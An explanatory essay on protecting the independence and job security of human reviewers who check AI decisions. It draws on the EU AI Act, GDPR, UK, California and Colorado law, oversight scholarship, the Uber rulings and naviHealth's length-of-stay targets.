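# Independence and reassignment of human reviewers who oversee AI decisions

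## Human reviewers of AI decisions and what the law asks of them

Public agencies, banks, employers and insurers use AI systems to decide, or help decide, matters such as whether to grant a loan, stop a benefit or dismiss a worker. An AI decision is a decision about a person or case that an automated system makes, or proposes for a human to confirm. Many laws require a human reviewer to check these decisions. A reviewer overrides a decision by rejecting, changing or reversing it. Most reviewers work for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer can lose time or money when a reviewer overrides a decision, yet it also pays reviewers, assigns their work and can end their jobs. The laws on human review regulate reviewers' powers and skills in some detail, but few regulate what the deployer may do to a reviewer who uses those powers.

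### Three kinds of reviewer

Some reviewers act before a decision takes effect. California created a role of this kind on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947. As National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains, the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a human to corroborate the result, using the data behind it or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, the employer may not use it. A second article, National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, gives the example of software that identifies an employee as chronically absent from timecards. A reviewer who reads the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave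 thereby stops the employer from using that output to dismiss. (The two articles disagree on the start date: the first gives 1 July 2027, the second 1 January 2027.)

Other reviewers hear appeals after the decision. Colorado provided for them in a law signed on 14 May 2026, which replaced the state's 2024 AI act. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law covers decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. A person who receives an adverse outcome may ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The act itself, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), limits that right to what is "commercially reasonable".

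The third kind of reviewer monitors a system in operation and looks for patterns across many outputs. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 26*). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) borrows an example that shows how much judgment this can take. The provider of a hiring tool promises that the tool will select every group at a rate at least 80% of that of the most successful group. The tool then invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised level, but with numbers this small the shortfall may not prove unfairness. The overseer, or the overseer's supervisor, will often have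 to decide whether to treat it as unfair.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer of an AI system. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must allow the overseer to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. It must also help the overseer remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

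The article does not define "authority" or "support", and it has no rule on how long an overseer stays in the role or on what grounds the deployer may remove them. The next paragraph, Article 26(3), preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when carrying out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. A deployer could cite that freedom when it reassigns an overseer. But the freedom exists for the purpose of carrying out oversight, so it is a weaker justification for reassigning people to reduce oversight. Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's other duties under EU and national law, including any under employment law.

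Article 26(2) might protect a reviewer indirectly, and Laux and Ruschemeier supply part of the argument. They note that Article 14 requires effective oversight, and that the causes of automation bias include workload, accountability and the social environment at work, much of which the deployer controls. They infer that deployers should have to make overseers aware of the bias to the extent that deployers control its causes, though Article 26 never mentions the bias. The same reasoning could cover penalties. An overseer who expects to lose the role for overriding has only nominal authority, and the deployer completely controls that expectation. This goes beyond their argument, which concerns bias and not retaliation, and the text gives it modest support. A deployer can answer that "authority" means the power to change an output, which the overseer had until reassigned.

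Proving that fear of a penalty had changed a reviewer's decisions would also be hard. The problem is much the same with automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that a single decision will rarely reveal such bias, and they expect courts to depend on experts who examine records such as the time stamps on oversight decisions. Article 26(6) helps a little because it requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

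None of these duties applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards on how to comply. The earlier date applies to systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, because these are standalone systems.

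### Human intervention under the GDPR

Data protection law addressed the subject earlier, in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions: the person's express consent, the needs of a contract, and authorisation by law. When the basis is consent or a contract, *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*, which contains Article 22, requires the organisation to offer at least "human intervention on the part of the controller". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is usually also the deployer. Under this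 wording, the reviewer acts for the organisation whose decision is in dispute.

PANELFIT, a research project on data protection, draws on guidelines from European data protection authorities to advise that the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. This advice is close in substance to Article 26(2) of the AI Act. Both address the reviewer's power to decide, but not whether the reviewer's position is secure.

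The EU's Court of Justice has since looked beyond formal powers in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which concerned a German credit agency that calculated scores and banks that used them to decide on loans. As Laux and Ruschemeier read it, the test is whether the final decision rested decisively on the earlier automated one, which is possible even if a bank employee had full power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a deployer could satisfy the oversight articles of the AI Act and still be taking automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The judgment therefore gives deployers some reason to care how their reviewers behave in practice. If reviewers stop overriding the system because they have seen a colleague lose the role for doing so, the organisation's decisions may come to rest decisively on the system's output. Article 22 would then apply to those decisions, but the colleague would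 gain no claim from it.

### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 with four new articles. The section has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under the new articles, a decision counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

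The new articles permit organisations to make most significant decisions without a human, provided that they inform the person affected and allow that person to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health data. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, London's local-government innovation office, with the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that human review therefore has two roles in the UK. It helps to determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is a safeguard that the organisation must provide if the decision does. The report adds that review must be timely and competent and "more than a token gesture".

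An organisation can benefit from employing a reviewer because the statutory safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply if the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. The Act does not make this exemption conditional on the reviewer's position in the organisation, but ministers could add such a condition. With Parliament's approval, they may make regulations specifying when involvement counts as meaningful, and the wording of the power does not limit them to considering the reviewer's skills. For instance, the regulations could provide that a review does not count if the organisation penalises the reviewer for overriding the AI's decisions.

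The same section sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if nobody takes that opportunity.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more fully. Its board adopted rules on automated decision-making in July 2025, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a human is properly involved. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three conditions for this: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it and any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

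An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed the definition after public comments, to focus on higher-risk uses with no human involvement and to simplify compliance. The change made the three conditions more important, because the rules no longer cover a business that meets them. A business that is still covered may avoid having to let consumers opt out of the technology if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to change the outcome, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

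The same package of rules requires some businesses to commission cybersecurity audits, and it gives the auditors protections that the three conditions for human involvement in AI decisions do not give reviewers. A senior executive must certify under penalty of perjury that the business has made no attempt to influence the auditor's decisions or assessments. If the business uses its own employees as auditors, the rules also regulate the reporting line, evaluation and pay of the highest-ranking one. These provisions show that the agency could write protections for a checker who works inside the business.

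Colorado's definition of meaningful human review regulates the reviewer's conduct most closely. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must have training and enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must also "not default to the system output". This last condition requires independent judgment, but under the same definition the deployer designates the reviewer, and the definition does not restrict the deployer's power to designate someone else. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on human review by 1 January 2027 and could address this point in them.

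Of the laws described so far, California's Senate Bill 947 comes closest to protecting reviewers. According to the National Law Review, it forbids retaliation against employees who exercise their rights under the law or assist its enforcement. This plainly covers a worker who asks for the data behind a dismissal. It is less clear whether it covers a reviewer who declines to corroborate the machine's output, since that person is performing an assigned task. Assisting enforcement more naturally means helping the labor commissioner or a prosecutor, though a lawyer could argue that it includes refusing to corroborate a bad output.

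The EU's Platform Work Directive expressly protects reviewers who override the algorithms of platforms such as delivery apps. Courts that assess whether a tribunal is independent look closely at its members' security of tenure, meaning that they can be removed only for stated reasons and by a fair procedure. For most other reviewers, ordinary employment law sets the terms of their job.

### What employment law provides by default

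In the United States, private employment is usually "at will", which means the employer may dismiss an employee at any time, for any reason that no law forbids, and need not give a reason. Statutes forbid particular reasons, such as race or retaliation for certain complaints, and an individual contract or union agreement can add protection. Many public employees have civil-service rights that private employees lack. By default, a private bank or insurer can dismiss a reviewer for overriding the AI too often, unless a specific rule makes that reason unlawful.

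European employers generally need a reason to dismiss an employee and must follow a procedure. In Britain, once an employee has served a qualifying period, the employer must show a reason recognised by the Employment Rights Act 1996, such as conduct, capability or redundancy, and must act reasonably in treating it as sufficient. Except in the smallest workplaces, German law requires a reason related to the employee's person or conduct, or to pressing operational needs. Australia has a comparable unfair dismissal law. In Canada, many employers may dismiss employees without cause if they give reasonable notice or pay in its place.

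Requiring an employer to give a reason for removing a reviewer protects the reviewer less than it may seem to, because the employer can describe frequent overrides as poor performance, or as disobedience if it has issued guidance on when to override. A labour court would then have to decide whether the reviewer was doing the job badly or unusually well, and it would often need to know which of the overridden decisions were wrong.

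Employers usually face even fewer obstacles to reassigning a reviewer, which means moving the reviewer to other duties or giving their cases to someone else while they remain employed. Employers on both sides of the Atlantic may generally redirect staff within the limits of the contract. A change drastic enough to break the contract can amount to a dismissal, and some countries require employers to use their discretion fairly. But an employee who keeps the same grade and pay will often have no dismissal to challenge, so the rules on reasons and procedure for dismissal do not apply.

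### An example from a benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency runs a model over its payments and the model flags 100 claims as overpaid. If a flag stands, the agency demands the money back. Two reviewers, A and B, separately check all 100 flags. A overrides 30 of them and B overrides 8, so they disagree on at least 22 claims, and on as many as 38 if they overrode none of the same flags. A's manager then moves A to other work at the same grade and pay, while B continues to review flags.

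Nobody at the agency has yet established how many of the 100 flags were wrong. A may have caught errors that B missed, or may have written off money that claimants owed. The manager has not said why A was reassigned. It may have been because of the overrides, because the manager thought A was careless, or because another office was short of staff. B has the same training as A and the same power to override, so the agency still has a reviewer who fits the wording of Article 26(2).

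## What it means for a reviewer to be independent

Independence is freedom from control or pressure by people with an interest in the outcome. Reviewer B at the benefits agency can override every flag, but B knows that A lost the work after overriding 30 flags, and nobody has told B why. If B now hesitates to override a doubtful flag, more training will not help, because B lacks independence. B may be brave enough to override it anyway, but not every reviewer will be, so independence has to come from rules.

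### Five parts of independence

Independence has five parts, and a deployer can take away one while leaving the others intact.

The most basic requirement for independence is the power to decide. A reviewer's override must take effect unless someone equally independent reverses it on appeal. If the reviewer can only recommend an override and a manager decides whether to accept it, the manager is the real reviewer.

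A reviewer must also be free from instructions about how to decide a particular case. The agency may not tell B to uphold the flag against a particular claimant. It may tell all its reviewers how to apply the rules, for example that a claimant who reported a pay rise on time owes nothing for that month, because this helps claimants in the same position get the same result. But a general rule that reviewers must uphold every flag with a risk score above 90 comes close to telling B how to decide particular cases, because it settles all of those cases before B opens a file.

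Security of position means that a reviewer may not be removed or reassigned because of their decisions in individual cases. It extends security of tenure to cover reassignment. A reviewer with a fixed term, such as three years, can have this security for the whole term, although the hope of renewal may create pressure towards the end.

A reviewer's salary, bonuses and promotion must not depend on the outcomes of their reviews. A €20 bonus for each override compromises the reviewer's independence, and so does a €20 deduction.

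The last part of independence is control over information and case allocation. The reviewer must have access to the whole file, including evidence that the system did not use. Reviewers don't need to choose their own cases, and a fixed rota or random allocation is enough. But nobody with an interest in the outcome should choose for them. Otherwise, a manager who cannot dismiss B or cut B's pay could still send the doubtful flags to a more compliant reviewer.

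### Whose pressure matters

The deployer is the most obvious source of pressure because it usually employs the reviewer. It may want more overrides or fewer. For example, a bank trying to lend more might press its reviewers to overturn the system's refusals.

The AI system's supplier also has an interest in few overrides, since frequent ones make its product look bad. It can rarely dismiss a reviewer, but it designs the screen the reviewer works from and writes the description of the system's limits. If the deployer also hires its reviewers through the supplier, the supplier gains an employer's powers over them.

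The person affected by an AI decision usually wants the reviewer to override it, and may compromise the reviewer's independence through a bribe, a threat or a friendship. Ordinary contact with that person does not reduce independence, and may be the best way to find out that the system is wrong.

Governments are a special case because they make the rules and often also deploy the system. A minister may properly change who qualifies for a benefit, but would interfere with reviewers' independence by pressing them to uphold the system's flag against one claimant, or by setting a savings target they can meet only by upholding most flags.

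### Impartiality, competence and accountability

Independence describes a reviewer's situation, while impartiality describes their attitude in a particular case. A reviewer under heavy pressure may still judge fairly. Independence removes pressure as a cause of bias but leaves other causes, such as dislike of the claimant.

Competence is the ability to do the task well. An independent reviewer who does not understand the benefit rules can still make mistakes.

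Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's decisions. It is compatible with independence as long as whoever judges the explanation has no stake in the outcome. The agency could require B to give written reasons, let claimants and the agency appeal, and publish how often appeals succeed. B's independence would be compromised if the manager whose budget depends on recovering overpayments decided whether B's reasons were good enough for B to keep the job.

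### Accounts of effective oversight

The main scholarly accounts concern effective oversight, and independence enters them indirectly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has:

- causal power, meaning the ability to change the system or its effects;
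- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know what would reduce it;
- self-control, meaning the ability to choose any available action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job can undermine;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests.

Someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, so the authors summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They leave competence out of the definition because it contributes by making a person more likely to meet the conditions already listed.

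A threat to reassign B is hard to classify under this scheme. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, from options that are real but unattractive. If the agency ignored B's overrides, B would have only a pseudo-option. If it accepts the overrides and then moves B to other work, overriding is a real but unattractive option. B keeps the causal power, but the threat gives B an interest that conflicts with the task, so it mainly affects B's intentions. Sterz and colleagues discuss a similar conflict, in which a manager must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the system that ranks them. They also suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may let an error stand if they doubt that they could justify overriding it. An agency could reduce that effect by also requiring reasons for upholding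 a flag.

The same authors compare the EU AI Act with their four conditions and find provisions that correspond to the first three but little on the fourth, the reviewer's intentions. Rules on tenure and pay would help here more than better software would. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops, concludes that a satisfying job may encourage the right intentions, but that designers may be unable to prevent people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

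*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies people by their causal role in a decision. Some are gates, meaning the process cannot produce a decision without them. Others are switches, meaning they can stop or change what the system decides by default. The California reviewer who must corroborate an output before an employer may use it is a gate, while someone who monitors a running benefits system is a switch. The paper defines a human overseer as a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the system and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce its risks. Under this definition, oversight is a switch's role, though one person may hold both roles. An employee who must click "approve" on every decision and does it without thinking is a gate but not an overseer.

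If a deployer removes a reviewer who must approve each decision (a gate), it has to find a replacement before it can make any more decisions, and it may look for a more compliant one. If it removes a reviewer who monitors the system and can stop it (a switch), the system keeps running, and people outside the organisation may never notice. Security of position is therefore particularly valuable for reviewers who monitor systems.

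Baum and Laux also warn that people who take part in a process may lack the distance to oversee it. When one person has to do both, they recommend adding a structurally independent overseer at another level, for example to look for patterns across many decisions. Their taxonomy also highlights independence from the machine. A clinician who has worked for years with an intensive-care warning system may come to see danger through its categories, even when overriding it. Oversight needs judgment that is at least partly independent of the system, which employment protections cannot provide.

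Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He takes the idea from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust by institutionalising distrust. They hold elections, divide powers and let courts review officials, so that citizens need not rely on officials' good character. Laux's six principles for oversight are justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability before the courts, and transparency.

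Periodical mandates seem to conflict with security of position. Laux is discussing outside auditors, who may go easy on a company to win its next contract. Mandatory rotation would give them less reason to do so, though he accepts that it can reduce expertise. For an employed reviewer, a short term that the deployer may renew would increase dependence, whereas a single long, non-renewable term would limit the reviewer's power without giving the deployer influence over it.

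A group of decision-makers is harder to corrupt or frighten than a single one, because there are more people to reach. The AI Act applies this idea to certain systems for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. With some exceptions for policing and migration, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But a second reviewer adds less independence if both reviewers answer to the same manager.

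### The Uber rulings

Uber also required two reviewers to agree before it deactivated a driver's account for suspected fraud, according to the law firm De Clercq. Software flagged the cases, and a risk team in Kraków reviewed them. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted this as meaningful human intervention, so the decisions were not solely automated and Article 22 of the GDPR did not restrict them.

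The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023, in one of three linked judgments on drivers' claims against Uber and Ola Cabs. Fountain Court Chambers (2023) reports that the court held the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the outcome for four drivers. Uber's internal protocols required the risk team to consider facts beyond the software's findings, but Uber did not show how the team had influenced the decisions on three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them. Uber had therefore breached Article 22 in those cases. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview with the driver before deactivating the account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened.

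The court also considered how the team worked in general. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. According to the trade publication TaxiPoint, Uber also failed to make the reviewers' qualifications clear.

These reasons concern what the reviewers did and knew, not whether Uber could penalise them for clearing a driver. The court might have accepted a reviewer who feared penalties but interviewed every driver, and it would probably have rejected one who was safe from penalties but left no trace of independent inquiry. The ruling still helps independent reviewers indirectly, because a deployer that wants to rely on human review must be able to prove that its reviewers affect decisions, and a record of overrides is good proof.

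In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority found that no human had intervened when Uber temporarily suspended drivers over suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber replied that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation.

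### The argument for protecting reviewers

The case for independence rests on four premises, each open to challenge: reviewers can catch errors, deployers sometimes gain from uncorrected errors, reviewers who fear a penalty defer to the system, and protection reduces that fear.

The claim that reviewers can catch errors faces the most serious challenge. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world, compared them with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. London police using live face recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often rejected algorithms' advice to release defendants before trial, usually detaining them instead, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants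 with the same risk score. Training reduced automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations of an output sometimes led people to trust it more when it was wrong.

More recent evidence supports the same objection. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and when the AI was better than the person. When the AI was no better, the combination did better than either alone. The objection therefore becomes stronger as AI systems improve.

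Reviewers can still catch some errors. Green himself cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The review cited in *Humanwashing* suggests that people add most when they have information that the system lacks, such as the protected leave recorded in an absent worker's file. According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, effectiveness depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. These factors can differ between tasks, so the premise holds for some reviewers and not for others. Deployers should test it before relying on it, as Green also recommends.

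The claim that deployers gain from errors is easier to defend. Suppose 20 of the benefits agency's 100 flags are wrong, and each leads it to demand €1,000. If five of those 20 claimants contest the demand and win, and the other 15 pay, the agency keeps €15,000 it was not owed. Errors can also cost deployers money, as the large Uber fine shows. But that fine came in 2026 for conduct between 2018 and 2022, and a manager deciding whether to keep a reviewer may be thinking about this year's budget. When errors hurt the deployer directly, as when a bank's model approves loans that borrowers cannot repay, the deployer has its own reason to value people who catch them. Protecting reviewers matters most when the losses fall on outsiders who seldom complain.

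Reviewers may defer because they fear a penalty, but also because they are short of time or inclined to trust the machine. The reviews at Uber could have been symbolic for either of the latter reasons. Some fear may even be useful, since people who expect to answer for their work may take more care. Sterz and colleagues say that accountability can either help or hinder oversight, and they hypothesise that override reports have a deterrent effect but do not measure it. The effect of accountability depends largely on which mistakes the deployer punishes. If B is penalised for a wrongful override but never for upholding a wrong flag, B is safest upholding nearly everything. Equal consequences for both mistakes would encourage care without favouring the system.

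Protecting a reviewer's job may reduce fear less than supporters hope. A deployer that cannot dismiss B can still withhold a promotion or write a lukewarm reference, and next time it can hire someone who rarely disagrees. This is a reason to protect all five parts of independence, not only the job. Protection could also keep careless reviewers in their jobs. That objection is easier to answer, because a good rule would permit removal for proven carelessness and have someone other than the manager with a stake in the outcome judge the proof.

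Protecting reviewers' independence is easier to check than other ways of improving oversight. An inspector can learn a good deal about independence from a reviewer's contract, the bonus scheme and the rules for allocating cases, although practice may differ from what is on paper. The effectiveness of oversight is harder to check because, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) observe in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, nobody has a clear standard for it. Checklists are cheaper than experiments but may approve oversight that does not work, and experimental results may not transfer from one setting to another.

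Green's other argument against human oversight would apply even if all four premises were true. He holds that requiring human reviewers legitimises flawed systems and shifts blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green adds that even ideal reviewers would make it harder to object to a system that should not exist, because correcting its errors would not make it just. He would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it.

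An independent reviewer could make a bad system look respectable, so protecting reviewers is no substitute for deciding whether to use the system. But Green's own proposal includes monitoring after adoption, such as tracking overrides to look for racial disparities, and these records are more useful if reviewers are free to override. In an office where people lose their jobs for overriding, a low override rate is poor evidence that the system is accurate. Protecting reviewers also answers part of his complaint about blame, because a deployer would find it harder to punish a reviewer for a failure that its own leaders caused.

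### Three test cases

Job security alone does not make a reviewer independent. A reviewer with a permanent post may be given only the flag and a risk score, with no access to the claimant's file. Whoever controls the file then largely controls the result. The reviewer lacks the fifth part of independence and, in the terms of Sterz and colleagues, epistemic access. The reason the file is missing also matters. If the agency withholds it, the agency is controlling the review, whereas a reviewer whose file was destroyed in a flood is badly informed but no less independent.

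Another reviewer has the full file and a secure job, but can earn a monthly bonus of €1,000, less €20 for every override. Under this scheme, A's 30 overrides would leave a bonus of €400, and B's eight would leave €840. This reviewer is not independent, even if they ignore the money and decide every case correctly, because independence depends on the arrangement and not on how well a particular person resists it. Paying a flat fee for each completed review would break the direct link between overrides and pay. But if overriding took longer than approving, the reviewer would earn less per hour by overriding, which could bring back a weaker link.

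A reviewer who has the case file, a secure post and a fixed salary can be independent but still prejudiced. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. Weakening reviewers' independence would be the wrong remedy, because it would expose unprejudiced reviewers to pressure too. An appeal, a second reviewer or a comparison of overrides by applicants' race could expose the pattern, and a secure post should not prevent the reviewer's removal once a fair procedure has proved it.

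## Pressure on reviewers through targets, pay and limits on overrides

A deployer can influence its reviewers without dismissing or reassigning them. It can limit how many decisions they override, or make each override take extra time and expose them to blame. The reviewers keep their jobs and their formal power to override, so the deployer may still appear to comply with laws on human review.

### How ordinary management discourages overrides

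The most direct way to limit overrides is a quota. The benefits agency might tell its reviewers to override no more than 10 flags in every 100. A target for results can have the same effect without mentioning overrides. If a reviewer handles 100 flags worth €1,000 each and the agency expects them to confirm €90,000 of overpayments, they can override at most 10 flags and still meet the target.

Time targets are a less obvious source of pressure. Suppose a reviewer needs 5 minutes to uphold a flag but 25 to override one, because an override means reading the whole file and writing reasons. Reviewer A, who overrides 30% of flags, spends an average of 11 minutes on each and finishes about 38 in a seven-hour day. Reviewer B, who overrides 8%, averages 6.6 minutes and finishes about 63. Only B can meet a target of 60 flags a day, so the target discourages overrides even if the manager who set it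 was thinking only about the backlog. Senior staff can face such targets too. The US Social Security Administration, for example, has set production goals for the judges who hear benefit appeals.

In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade badly. The workshops were held to gather ideas for designing software, so they are better evidence of how people cope with a time limit than of how many errors it makes them miss.

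Requiring a superior to approve each override can be a useful second check. But if reviewers need approval only to override, nobody checks the flags they wrongly uphold, and reviewers must go to their superior every time they disagree with the system. A superior with their own savings target also has a reason to refuse.

Blame can be just as one-sided. Suppose a reviewer would receive blame *c* for a mistaken override and *d* for mistakenly upholding a flag, and thinks the flag is wrong with probability *p*. The expected blame is *c*(1 − *p*) for overriding and *dp* for upholding, so a reviewer who wants only to avoid blame will override when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *d*). If both mistakes bring equal blame, the reviewer overrides any flag they think is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings four times as much blame, the reviewer must be more than 80% sure the flag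 is wrong before overriding it. If nobody is ever blamed for upholding a flag, *d* is zero, and even a reviewer who is 99% sure the flag is wrong is safer upholding it.

Extra paperwork and pay deductions work slightly differently, because they burden the reviewer even when the override is correct. Some laws that protect people who check their own employer forbid basing their pay or promotion on outcomes, but the rules on human review described so far do not.

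### The targets at naviHealth

The most detailed public account of such pressure comes from American health insurance. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages rehabilitation care for insurers that offer Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare programme for older and disabled people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing them with similar people in a database of six million. A case manager runs the algorithm, gathers the medical records and decides whether to seek more time for the patient or recommend that payment stop. One of naviHealth's physicians then makes the final decision.

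Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for naviHealth's case managers. In 2022, patients' stays had to be within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023, naviHealth narrowed the margin to less than 1%. It calculated the figure across a group of patients, so ten patients with a combined projection of 100 days could stay for 101. If one needed five extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of four days early.

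The target therefore worked much like a quota on overrides, measured in days. One case manager had 27 patients, and up to 40 in a busy week. The algorithm gave one of these patients 17 days. If it had given all 27 the same, a 1% margin would have allowed the case manager about four and a half extra days for all of them combined.

Former employees told the reporters that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the additional days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. When a reviewer has missed both targets and deadlines, it can be hard to prove which led to the firing.

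The company also put pressure on staff through supervision. Managers questioned employees who tried to extend stays, and asked whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining. When patients appealed, which usually added several days to a stay, managers asked what had gone wrong. If a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, one training document instructed case managers to reply that the projection already allowed for severity and to ask why this patient would be any different.

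Case managers could only recommend more time, and those interviewed said the physicians refused most of their requests. In 2021 several complained internally that physicians had stopped payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth told STAT it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

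UnitedHealth says that it does not use the tool to deny care or encourage employees to do so, and that medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria. According to naviHealth, the 1% target relied on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The company says supervisors would look into why a case manager missed it. Even on this account, a case manager who sought longer stays than the tool predicted could expect questions that a colleague who followed the prediction would avoid.

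The documents are strong evidence that the targets existed. The evidence of how naviHealth enforced them is weaker, because it comes from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous. Some of these employees thought the algorithm was useful and objected only to how managers applied it. Unnecessarily long stays were also a real problem, and nursing homes had profited from them for years. But the target measured how closely stays matched their predicted length rather than how many days were unnecessary, so it penalised justified extensions as much as wasteful ones.

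Judges have found that insurers stopped paying for some patients' care too early. In 2019 naviHealth's algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". The case shows that the prediction could be badly wrong for an individual. It does not show that the percentage targets STAT described caused such errors, because it happened before those targets and before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth.

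### The Lokken lawsuit

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the insurer used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. The article says UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation.

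In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law pre-empted most of their claims, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that American law implies in contracts. Both depend on insurance documents that said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The court may therefore have to decide, much as in the Uber case, whether people really made the decisions that the company attributed to them.

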